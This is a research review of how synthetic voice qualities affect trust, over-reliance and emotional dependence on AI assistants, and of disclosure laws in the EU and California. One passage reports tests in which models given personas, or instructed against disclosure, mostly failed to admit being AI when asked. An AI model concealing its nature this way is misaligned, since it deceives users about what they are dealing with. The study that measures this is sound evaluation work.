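Economists measure trust with a game in which a player receives a sum of money and can invest any part of it with a partner. The experimenter triples the investment, and the partner decides how much to give back. Torre, Goslin and colleagues used this game in *Trust in artificial voices* (2018) to test whether an impression of a voice lasts after people see how its owner behaves.

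In the first experiment, 44 British people played 20-round games with a computer partner and had £8 to invest in each round. Before each decision, they heard the partner comment on strategy in either a standard southern English accent or a Liverpool one. Earlier research had found that people trust the southern accent more. Some partners were generous and always returned more than the player had invested, while others were mean and always returned less. The second experiment had 108 players and compared the southern accent with a Birmingham one.

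| Average investment per round | Generous partner | Mean partner |
|---|---|---|
| Southern accent (first experiment) | £6.34 | £2.14 |
| Liverpool accent | £5.30 | £3.06 |
| Southern accent (second experiment) | £5.81 | £3.05 |
| Birmingham accent | £5.46 | £3.56 |

The partner's behaviour mattered far more than the accent. A generous partner earned more money with the southern accent, but a mean one earned less by about the same amount, so on average the accent made almost no difference. Torre and colleagues suggest that people punish a partner who sounded trustworthy and then let them down, and are more forgiving of one who never sounded trustworthy.

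Investing with a mean partner is a kind of over-reliance, because the player always loses money by doing so. On that reading, the voice that made the better first impression led to less over-reliance, the opposite of the invented example. Players still invested about a third of their money with the mean partners, perhaps because they were slow to learn or hoped to get better returns from them eventually.

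These partners were called computers, but their voices were recordings of real people. A third experiment used a small humanoid robot that spoke in either a woman's recorded voice or a robotic version of it, made by flattening the pitch and adding a filter. The 120 players invested 8.1 units out of 10 with a generous robot and 4.5 with a mean one. They invested slightly more with the generous robot when it had the robotic voice, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the second half of the game, they invested more with the mean robot when it had the natural voice.

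In *If your device could smile* (2020), a later investment-game study by members of the same team, players trusted a virtual partner more when its voice sounded as if it was smiling, and this advantage persisted even when the partner treated them badly. A cheerful voice may therefore have a more lasting effect on trust than a prestigious accent, but the comparison is weak because the two were tested in separate experiments with different voices. *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, by Schanke, Burtch and Ray, also used the investment game and found that agents elicited trust when they spoke in a clone of the player's own voice.

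Unlike Alexa users, players in the game found out after every round how their partner had treated them. Someone who asks an assistant when a bridge was built and gets the wrong year will probably never find out. If bad experience is what corrects a good first impression, users who don't notice the errors will keep that impression.

### Choosing dinner by voice

Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, studied everyday choices between meals. They used ChatGPT to write short meal descriptions, paired meals of similar type and healthiness, and had three synthetic voices read the descriptions aloud. One was an older concatenative voice from Amazon, and the other two came from a neural system. Fifty listeners found the neural voices easier to understand, more enjoyable and better suited to suggesting food.

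Another 101 people then chose the more appealing meal from each of four pairs. For 73 of them, the older voice read one option and a neural voice read the other, while the rest heard only the older voice. People tended to choose the meals that the neural voices described. The researchers call the effect small to medium (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The result is weaker than it looks. The statistical test seems to count each of the 73 people twice, once for the meals they chose from the neural voice and once for those they chose from the older one. The older voice was also much slower, at 100 words a minute compared with 150 and 180, and its pitch varied less, so people may have chosen meals whose descriptions sounded livelier or were easier to follow. Dubiel and colleagues cite another experiment, with animated characters, in which people found a concatenative voice more trustworthy than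 a neural one, so the preference may have nothing to do with trust.

The participants also didn't think the voice had mattered much. They rated seven possible influences on their choices, and the way the assistant presented the meals got the lowest average rating, well below the ingredients. People who said the voice was important to their decisions were no more likely to pick the neural options. The participants may have been unaware of the voice's influence, or it may have had little influence on many of them.

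A preference for pasta or soup can't be wrong, so the experiment can't measure over-reliance. It suggests that a voice can influence people's choices when they don't care much either way. People with a strong reason to prefer one answer might be harder to persuade.

### False answers in an authoritative voice

Two experiments come closer to answering this question. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 36 young Chinese people choose between pieces of information that a female synthetic voice read aloud in Mandarin. One option was a false statement the researchers wanted them to pick. The table shows how often participants picked it when the voice was neutral and when it had a particular character.

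| Character of the voice | Chose the false option, neutral voice | Chose the false option, altered voice |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| Friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% |

These effects are very large, and they probably don't come from the voice alone. The researchers adjusted the wording slightly to suit each voice. The false statement also seems to have been the only one in the altered voice, which would have made it stand out. An ordinary assistant reads everything in the same voice. Across the study's recordings, the authoritative voice had an average pitch of 238 Hz, less than one semitone below the neutral voice's 248 Hz, and was a little slower, with a noisier voice quality. Such changes alone seem unlikely to more than triple the number of people who choose a falsehood.

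Only 36 people took part, with an average age of 23, so the percentages are also imprecise. For the neutral voice alone, they ranged from 23 to 35 per cent.

The friendly voice had opposite effects on reliance and trust. It made people more likely to pick the false statement in the choice task. But in another task, where people rated their trust in false claims on a seven-point scale, it lowered trust from 4.91 to 4.42. One participant said the friendliness "felt too casual for the context". The two tasks used different material, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a company that tested the voice with ratings alone might have concluded that it was harmless.

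Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the same voices also made people more willing to accept true statements, so it's unclear whether an authoritative voice makes people worse at spotting errors or just more willing to agree.

### The same advice in two voices

In a German experiment from November 2026 that kept the words identical, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (*What's the Difference?*) asked 81 people to read short descriptions of a patient's symptoms and choose the most likely of three diagnoses. Participants then heard an AI recommendation that agreed with or contradicted their choice, and chose again.

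Each person heard both voices. The human-like one was a woman's voice from ElevenLabs, with expressive delivery, audible breaths and an occasional "ähm". The mechanical one was a Microsoft voice that the researchers made lower, slightly slower and flat. Participants clearly heard the difference.

People changed their diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2 per cent of the time when it agreed. The choice of voice made no detectable difference to either figure, to confidence or to the time people took to decide. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had predicted that the human-like voice would have more influence because it would seem more credible.

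This is the best evidence against the idea that a human-sounding voice makes people follow advice, though it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Each participant heard two contradicting recommendations in each voice, so the comparison uses 162 decisions per voice. If we treat those decisions as independent, which is only roughly right, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points either way. The study could therefore have missed a real effect as large as the 10-point rise for right answers in the invented example.

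The breaths and hesitations also make the result harder to interpret, because filled pauses affected how confident a speaker sounded in research that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite. An "ähm" before a diagnosis might make the AI seem both more human and less sure of itself, and the two effects could cancel out. A warm, fluent voice might have had a stronger effect. A voice can also sound human without being likeable, which is the quality most companies want.

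The researchers weren't doctors and no clinician had checked the cases, so they didn't score any diagnosis as right or wrong. The experiment measures reliance but not over-reliance. Still, the AI based its disagreement on what people had chosen, not on the symptoms, so it would have steered anyone who started with the best diagnosis towards a worse one. People followed it nearly half the time in either voice. The content of the advice, or the fact that it came from an AI, may be enough on its own to cause a good deal of over-reliance.

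An experiment that answered the question properly would keep the words the same, as the German study did, and include wrong answers, as the Chinese study did, along with right answers for comparison.

### A warm chatbot that doesn't speak

The closest direct test of warmth and over-reliance used a text chatbot rather than a voice. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot offered an answer to each, and was right on three and wrong on three. For the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants.

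About half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one, which gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could check the answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

The chatbot's warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with its wrong answers (estimated effect 0.72 in log-odds, p = 0.030). The estimated effect for right answers was also a near doubling of the odds, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (0.66, p = 0.057).

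The estimated effects of warmth for right and wrong answers are almost the same, and the fact that only one is statistically significant doesn't make them different. The simplest reading is that warmth made people more willing to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, much like the voice in the invented example. Yazan and colleagues instead emphasise the result for wrong answers and suggest that warmth sways people when conflicting sources have left them unsure. If the simpler reading is correct, a warm style would do the most harm on questions that chatbots often get wrong, like the ones these researchers chose.

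Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who accepted the chatbot's error might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer. The statistical model adjusted for how much people trusted chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants reported both after seeing the chatbot's answers, so warmth may have influenced those reports, which makes the effect of warmth harder to isolate.

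Warmth didn't detectably affect whether people checked the chatbot's answers either; that depended mainly on the person. Eighty-two people looked at a website other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere. When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to believe the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those disliked it.

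A warm voice could have a larger or smaller effect than the chatbot's warmth did. It might have a larger one because a voice can sound warm even while reading a plain sentence, whereas the chatbot's warmth came entirely from words and emojis. Spoken answers are probably also harder to check, because there are no links to click and the user may be driving or have wet hands. But the people in this study already found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, at 4.8 out of 7. An assistant's default voice may seem about as warm, so making it slightly warmer might not change much.

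### Judging accuracy, and being persuaded

Studies comparing speech with text have found that speech makes answers more convincing. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans use what appeared to be a language model. Participants who heard a voice read the answers as well as seeing the text rated the information as more accurate than those who only read it. Participants also rated answers as more accurate when the system called itself "I" rather than "the system", but only in one of the contexts the researchers tested.

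A higher rating for the same answer is a bit worrying, although believing a right answer more strongly is an improvement. People might also rate an answer highly and still check it before doing anything important. The experiment compared having a voice with having none, so it can't show what a more likeable voice would add.

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voorveld and colleagues (2025) found synthetic speech more persuasive than equivalent text when it responded to what the user had said. A persuasive voice will spread falsehoods as readily as facts if people don't notice the difference. But in Snyder and colleagues' experiment with vaccine misinformation, an assistant whose personality matched the listener's did not clearly make the falsehoods more convincing.

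### Enjoyment and the risks people ignore

Besides accepting wrong answers, people may depend on an assistant too much by overlooking the risks of having one in the house. In October 2026, KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* described a survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen, a business professor at the University of Kansas, and his colleagues. Users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness had no direct link with perceived risk once the researchers accounted for enjoyment.

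Chen's explanation is that people can't inspect what happens to their data, so they rely on how the assistant makes them feel. This is plausible and fits the pattern of answers. But a single survey can't fully support the headline, because the researchers measured everything by asking the same people and did not change anyone's assistant.

The same pattern could arise in other ways. People who worry about having a microphone in the kitchen may enjoy the assistant less because of that worry, and may also be less inclined to call it human-like. People who like gadgets may answer every question positively. The researchers used structural equation modelling, a method that estimates how well a proposed chain of causes fits the correlations in the data. The reverse chain can often fit just as well, and the method can't be used to tell which is right without outside information, such as an experiment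 that randomly assigns some users an assistant with a more human-like voice.

Perceived risk is also weak evidence of actual risk. If people stop worrying about a minor danger because they enjoy using an assistant, no harm is done. The survey would be more alarming if the users who felt safest had also been careless, for example by reading out their card numbers.

Some people say they would accept errors in exchange for a more human-like system. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 Americans about ChatGPT and Google for *Personality over Precision*, which did not refer to voices either. They asked whether people would prefer ChatGPT for being human-like "despite incorrect or misleading information". On a five-point scale, daily users of both services averaged 3.5 and people who used only Google daily averaged 2.7. The daily users of both also trusted ChatGPT more, so they may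 have assumed that the errors would be rare. Some of them might also feel differently if a wrong answer caused them real trouble.

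## Does an expressive voice make people emotionally dependent?

An expressive voice probably doesn't make most people emotionally dependent, at least within a month. Researchers assigned people to type to ChatGPT or to talk with it in a neutral or an engaging voice, and found no significant difference in how dependent on it they became. Some people rely heavily on chatbots for comfort, and heavy users tend to fare worse, but it is hard to tell whether the voice contributes to this.

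Emotional dependence is harder to define than reliance on wrong answers, because nobody can say how much comfort from a chatbot is too much. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) look instead at how people use AI. They consider reliance on it for emotional support excessive when it becomes compulsive, replaces other people or weakens the user's own judgement. Affection for a chatbot doesn't meet that definition by itself, nor does enjoying a voice that sounds fond of you while doubting that it feels anything.

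### What OpenAI feared in 2024

OpenAI raised this concern when it released GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. Its *GPT-4o System Card*, a 2024 report on the model's risks, describes early testers who said things that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks seemed harmless but wanted to know what would happen over a longer period.

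OpenAI suggested that people who form relationships with an AI might need less human company, which could help lonely people but damage healthy relationships. It also thought long use might change people's manners, since users can interrupt the model whenever they like. The company promised to study emotional reliance and audio's role in it.

A remark about a last day together could easily be a joke, and a few anecdotes from testers can't show how common such feelings are or whether the voice caused them. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published better evidence from a randomised trial and from real ChatGPT conversations.

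### A month of talking or typing

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave people ChatGPT accounts to use for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished and earned $100.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three formats. One group typed. The other two used Advanced Voice Mode, with instructions that made it more professional and emotionally distant than usual for one group and more engaging than usual for the other. Participants also got a male or female voice at random and one of three kinds of task. Some had personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some had practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything.

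In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that neither the format nor the task had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. With about 327 people in each format, a comparison between two formats had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small. The trial could have missed a slight effect, but it probably would have detected a large one on the average user.

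An earlier account of the results, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), was more favorable to voice. It found that, among people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice did better than those who typed.

| Outcome | Scale | First measured | Either voice compared with text, at equal use | With more use |
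|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Start | Lower | Higher |
| Socialising | 0 to 5 | Start | No difference reported | Lower |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 | Lower | Higher |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 | Lower | Higher |

The advantage of voice depended on how long people used the chatbot. Among those who used it for longer, people with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than people who typed.

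Comparing voice and text users who spent equal time with the chatbot can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the format may affect how long people use it. Suppose mildly lonely people would talk to an engaging voice for ten minutes a day but type for only five. The ten-minute voice users would then include many mildly lonely people, while nearly all the ten-minute typists would be very lonely. Voice would look better at ten minutes even if it had helped nobody. It would also look better at five minutes, because the mildly lonely would have left that voice group. Adjusting for people's initial loneliness would reduce the problem but wouldn't account for unmeasured differences. Comparing the groups as assigned is safer, and that comparison showed no difference between them.

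What people said to the assistants is also some evidence against the idea that an expressive voice draws them into intimacy. Fang and colleagues found that participants disclosed more about themselves in text than in speech. The engaging voice used more emotional cues in its replies than the neutral voice did, but Phang and colleagues did not find the same difference in what users said back. The text version of ChatGPT gave more emotional replies than either voice.

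Perhaps people find it easier to type a confession than to say it aloud, especially with someone in the next room. Nearly 70 per cent of participants had also never used ChatGPT's voice mode before the trial, so they might have opened up more after a few months.

The trial has other weaknesses as a test of expressive voices. The instructions for the engaging voice changed what it said as well as how it sounded. People assigned to a voice could also type, which would make the groups more alike. The researchers first measured dependence a week into the trial, so comparing changes from that point would miss any earlier ones. More than 60 per cent of the recruits didn't finish, and they may have been those who found the chatbot least appealing or had the least stable lives. The participants used an older system than GPT-Live, whose murmurs of "mhmm" might make it feel more like company.

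### Heavy users

Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes a day, but a few used it far more. Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use it more had worse outcomes, whichever format they used. Among the heaviest users, socialising fell while dependence and problematic use rose.

The researchers assigned the format at random but not the amount of use, so heavy use could be a cause of dependence, a result of it, or both. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have been lonelier at the end of the month and might also have talked to ChatGPT more.

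An engaging voice might still do harm by keeping people talking. Phang and colleagues report that the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set task. This is the trial's best evidence for OpenAI's original worry, but it is weak. The heaviest tenth was only about 98 people, spread over nine combinations of format and task, so chance would put a few more people in some combinations than in others. And if the voice had greatly increased use, and the extra use had greatly increased dependence, people with the engaging voice should have ended up more dependent on average, but any difference was too small to detect.

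Participants as a whole were less lonely at the end of the four weeks but also socialised less. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) provides part of the missing comparison, though it didn't concern voices. The 306 people who gave up AI chatbots for two weeks became less lonely and more sociable than the 319 people in a control group. But participants must have known whether they had given up chatbots, and may have guessed what the researchers expected.

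In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) instead gave people a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games, and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Both results may be right. Giving up an established habit is a bigger change than adding a short daily task, and the smaller experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

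### Why voice looks more emotional in ordinary use

In real use, voice conversations are much more emotional than text conversations. Phang and colleagues used a language model to search 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024 for signs such as users seeking support or expressing affection. Most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text.

This may differ from the trial's result because people in ordinary life choose when to use voice. Someone may well choose it to talk about an argument she had with her sister, then type when she needs help with a spreadsheet. People who like talking to ChatGPT may also be lonelier or more sociable than those who don't, or have more privacy at home. Any of these would make voice conversations more emotional even if the voice itself had no effect. Random assignment removes such differences, and in the trial the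 text version gave more emotional replies.

The older Standard Voice Mode read replies aloud with text-to-speech, while Advanced Voice Mode was much more expressive. Advanced Voice Mode had slightly fewer of these signs at the time, though it should have had more if expressiveness made conversations emotional. Phang and colleagues suggest that people hadn't got used to it yet. The kinds of people who used each mode may also have differed, so this is only weak evidence against an effect of expressiveness.

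Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode and found that most signs of emotional use were rare or absent for most users, appearing, for example, in less than 1 per cent of their conversations. In the top tenth of users, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Over time, most users' conversations became less emotional or stayed about the same. A small number of users' conversations became more emotional, but a life event could explain the increase as easily as the chatbot could.

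An average can hide a serious effect on a small group. If an engaging voice made one person in a hundred badly dependent, that would be about three of the 327 people who used that format in the trial. The trial's result is therefore reassuring about typical users but is weak evidence about the most vulnerable.

### From fondness to attachment

Psychologists use "attachment" to mean something stronger than fondness. A child attached to a parent seeks them out when frightened, feels safer near them and is distressed by separation. Behavioural addiction differs from attachment and usually involves losing control over an activity and continuing it despite the harm.

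*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The review found that people can form personally meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. It instead describes a wide spectrum of involvement. Twelve studies is a small number for such a broad question, and a lack of proof doesn't mean that nobody is attached or addicted. Still, without that proof, a high score on a dependence questionnaire, like the one in the ChatGPT trial, shouldn't be read as a diagnosis.

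Some users react strongly when a companion changes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when their AI companion got a personality update. Nguyen and colleagues describe similar reactions, including anxiety and trouble sleeping, to the closure of the companion app Soulmate. This looks like the separation distress that attachment involves, though people also mourn fictional characters. Users of ChatGPT's voice mode told Phang and colleagues that changes to its voice or personality mattered to them, and heavy users reported slightly more distress about such changes than others did. Replacing a voice may therefore upset some people even if the new one is better.

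Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations, excluding role-play, that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour linked to excessive reliance in 72 conversations (63 per cent), but visible harm in only 12 (11 per cent). Those behaviours were infrequent, appearing in fewer than one in ten of the users' messages. However, people may not have donated their most troubling conversations, and a chat log won't show that a user has stopped seeing friends unless the user mentions it. The study also didn't compare speech with text.

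### Preferring a chatbot next time

People may come to prefer a chatbot's company without being dependent on it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed people's preferences in the 28-day ChatGPT trial. Daily conversations increased people's preference for discussing personal issues with an AI and reduced their preference for discussing them with a human, but only when the conversations turned personal.

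They also ran two experiments in which people chose to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then spent five minutes texting with whichever one the researchers randomly assigned. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had asked for an AI. But texting with the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had originally wanted a human, so this kind of shift evidently doesn't require a voice.

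Beforehand, people expected a human to be more supportive than an AI (by 0.79 points) but also more judgemental (by 1.32 points). This suggests that a more human voice might make an assistant more comforting but also remind users of the judgement they hoped to avoid. That would fit the finding that people disclosed more in text, although none of these experiments tested this explanation.

### Older people and a chatbot called Ami

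Older people are an obvious market for talking companions, because many live alone and some find typing difficult. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design had 140 people aged 60 to 89 try Ami Chat, a chatbot that speaks and appears as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. People who found it more human-like were less inclined to use it in daily life, according to Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026). Those who found it authentic, or felt as if they were talking to a friend, were more inclined to use it.

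The headline goes further than the evidence. Everyone tried the same chatbot, so nobody chose between one that pretended to be human and one that didn't. People who called Ami human-like may have differed from the others in ways that also made them less keen. The result may also depend on the other variables in the statistical model. If the researchers compared people who found Ami equally authentic and friendly, the remaining human-likeness might be mostly the unsettling kind. The cartoon may also have affected the ratings, so the result might not apply to a voice alone.

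The survey gives some idea of who might be at risk of depending on a chatbot, although wanting to use one isn't the same as depending on it. Asian Scientist reports that people who rated their health less positively were keener to use Ami, a pattern linked mainly to lower satisfaction with life and trouble concentrating. These people may benefit most from a companion that is always available and also find it hardest to give up.

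## What can designers and lawmakers do about it?

The simplest remedy is to have an assistant tell people that it is a machine, which EU law has generally required since August 2026. This helps people who would otherwise take it for a person. It probably does much less for someone who already knows that Alexa is a machine but trusts it too much. Designers could try to help those users by changing how the voice sounds, but the evidence that this would work is mostly indirect, and expressive voices have benefits worth keeping.

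### Answering "Are you human?"

Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, propose that a model should always say it is an AI when someone directly asks. They want the disclosure to come from the model because a company can leave a label off its website and a phone call has nowhere to display one. Audio watermarks can help people check a recording afterwards, but software still struggles to detect synthetic speech during a live call.

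The proposal covers only questions about whether the system is human. A companion chatbot playing a character could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a woman?", which the researchers treat as questions about a role, but it would have to break character if the user asked "Are you a human?" They also considered a universal safe phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any system identify itself. They rejected it partly because it would protect only people who had heard of it, and partly because fraudsters would know which phrase to train a model to ignore.

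To find out what existing systems do, the researchers asked six models 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each. With two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, they also asked the questions aloud in six synthetic voices.

When the instructions only described a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time, though EVI did so much less often. Giving a model a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, could bring the rate below half for most of them in text. When the instructions forbade disclosure, every model disclosed less than 1.5 per cent of the time in text. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to those instructions still left the rate below 25 per cent.

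GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI's results were mixed. The added sentence improved GPT-4o's spoken answers under every kind of instruction but hardly changed EVI's. Two systems are too few to tell whether speech generally makes models disclose more often. Both are also older than GPT-Live, and every trial was a single question in English.

These results weaken one of the arguments for the proposal. Gausen and colleagues argue that companies building on a model can't remove disclosure that is part of the model, but in their own tests one line of instructions removed it almost completely. They want developers to train models to disclose regardless of a company's instructions. That seems feasible, since most disclosure rates were high under ordinary instructions, but they didn't test it.

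People also have to think of asking. Someone who gets a panicked call from what sounds like her daughter probably won't.

### What knowing doesn't change

Disclosing that a voice is a computer's corrects a mistaken belief about who is talking. It won't stop people hearing a personality, since Nass and Lee's students heard one in a voice they knew was a computer's. It may change how people respond. An AI label did so in Fan and Liu's experiment, but it was compared with a human label. Siri's users already know they are talking to a computer, so a reminder may add little.

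Knowing that advice comes from an AI doesn't stop people following bad advice either. Participants in the German diagnosis experiment knew that an AI was advising them and still often switched to its answer. They couldn't tell from the word "AI" how often the system was wrong. It might help more to tell users that an assistant gets, say, one question in ten about medicines wrong. Developers would have to measure the error rate, and it would change with every update.

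A spoken notice takes only a few seconds, but people stop noticing warnings they hear every day. Frequent reminders would also spoil role-play for people who enjoy it, which is one reason Gausen and colleagues would have the model wait until the user asks.

### What an expressive voice is good for

Pauses and stress help listeners follow a sentence. In "turn left after the church, not before it", a driver needs to hear "after" and "before" clearly. A flat voice leaves the listener to work out the emphasis, which is tiring when listening to a long article.

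Hundreds of millions of adults can't read, and many others find reading difficult because of dyslexia or poor sight. For some of them, speech is the only way to use a chatbot without help. Even an artificial-sounding voice provides most of that benefit, though a more natural one probably makes long answers easier to take in.

An assistant that offered only warm, slow voices would serve some blind people badly. Many experienced users of screen readers (programs that read out what is on a screen) listen at several hundred words a minute, and some prefer old rule-based voices because they stay clear at that speed. Apple added one of these voices, Eloquence, to the iPhone in 2022.

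Some people who have lost the ability to speak use text-to-speech to talk to their families. An expressive voice lets them tell a joke or comfort someone, and in their case the emotion is the speaker's own. A blanket ban on emotional synthetic speech would take that away.

Enjoyment counts too. If a remedy makes a product duller for millions of people, it ought to prevent a fair amount of harm.

### Sounding like a machine

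A recognisably synthetic voice would remind listeners throughout a conversation that they were talking to a machine, even if they had missed the notice at the start. A designer could do this without making the audio bad, for example by adding a slight electronic tone to otherwise clear speech.

This seems most useful for phone calls, where people may not know who is calling and, as Lavan and colleagues found, can easily mistake a cloned voice for a real one.

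The case for a mechanical voice is weaker when users already know the assistant is a machine. In the German experiment, a mechanical voice didn't make people measurably more cautious, as they followed it about as often as a human-like one. Schreibelmayr and Mara's listeners also found a voice with a metallic echo much less pleasant than a real woman's.

Reducing emotion only for factual tasks would have fewer drawbacks, because the assistant could still be lively in conversation and sober about medicines. Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives this idea some support, since their emotional voice made people much more likely to choose a false statement, though the wording probably contributed. But their authoritative voice had about as large an effect, so a designer who replaced a cheerful voice with one like a newsreader's might make things worse.

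### Sounding unsure

Assistants tend to give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. *Look at Me When I Talk to You* (2021), a study of people using Alexa, describes how this made users slower to realise that something had gone wrong. The researchers suggest that an assistant's delivery should vary with its confidence in the answer, as a person's does, but they did not test this.

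Designers could start with how people sound when they are unsure. *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (2011) found that prosody, including that of individual words and the words around them, helps predict how certain a speaker sounds. The researchers also used prosody to guess which of two phrases a speaker was unsure about. An assistant might therefore be able to sound unsure about a date but confident about the rest of the sentence.

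Whether that would help depends on how well the assistant can predict its own errors. As an invented example, suppose it answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and users accept 80 per cent of the answers that sound confident and 40 per cent of those that sound unsure.

| When the assistant sounds doubtful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 640 | 160 |
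| On 200 answers, 120 of them wrong | 608 | 112 |
| On 200 answers chosen at random | 576 | 144 |

Users accept 48 fewer wrong answers and 32 fewer right ones when doubt is well placed, compared with 16 fewer wrong answers and 64 fewer right ones when it is random.

With *c* again standing for the cost of accepting a wrong answer relative to the gain from accepting a right one, sounding doubtful about an answer is worthwhile when its chance of being wrong is more than

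1 / (1 + *c*)

The threshold is 50 per cent for a film's running time, with *c* at 1, and about 9 per cent for a dose of medicine, with *c* at 10. An assistant with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong should therefore sound doubtful about the dose but not about the running time.

Language models are often wrong without any sign of doubt, so the threshold may be hard to apply. Hesitations can also make a voice seem more human, and users may mistake an "um" for a slow connection. Saying "I'm not certain about this" is harder to misunderstand. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid a doubtful tone, since listeners in the voice-cloning study rated AI voices better when they sounded confident.

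### Letting people choose

Designers can let users set the voice's pace and expressiveness, which takes little work and allows for differences in taste. Control over pace is especially useful to people who need fast speech.

Letting people choose an assistant's voice may not make them more careful, though. In Snyder and colleagues' misinformation experiment, the link between feeling similar to an assistant and finding it credible was stronger among people who had picked its voice. People will choose a voice they like, and they may be slow to question it. If they can describe the voice they want in words, the result may also reflect stereotypes about who sounds competent or kind. Many people never open the settings, so the default still matters most.

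### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems for direct use by people to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover voice assistants. They recommend a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A chime alone isn't enough, and neither is a vague reference to an "assistant". The system should also disclose what it is when someone asks, much as Gausen and colleagues had proposed four months earlier. For AI companions, health advice and some other sensitive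 uses, the Commission says periodic reminders will probably be necessary.

The sound of the voice matters mainly to the exception for obvious cases, because a robotic voice makes it more obvious that a system is artificial than a human-sounding one does. But the Commission would allow the exception only when there is almost no doubt. It also rules out the exception for products open to the general public if children, elderly people or other vulnerable users might find the interaction less obvious. An oven that talks only about cooking settings might qualify, but Alexa probably wouldn't. Companies therefore have little legal reason to make an assistant sound more robotic.

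Article 50 also requires synthetic audio to carry a machine-readable mark. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The mark is meant for software to read, so it needn't change what listeners hear. Organisations that use emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it. That duty covers emotion a machine detects in its users, not the emotion in its own voice.

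None of these duties limits how warm or persuasive a voice may sound. The Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm might apply to a voice designed to pressure people, but it is very unlikely to apply to an ordinary cheerful assistant.

### California and China

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must give clear notice that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. At least every three hours, they must also tell users they know are minors to take a break and remind them that the chatbot isn't human.

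The law comes closest to regulating tone of voice in its exemption for smart speakers, which covers stand-alone devices that do not sustain a relationship or produce output "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". The law doesn't mention tone of voice, but the more a device's voice stirs users' emotions, the harder it may be for its maker to claim the exemption.

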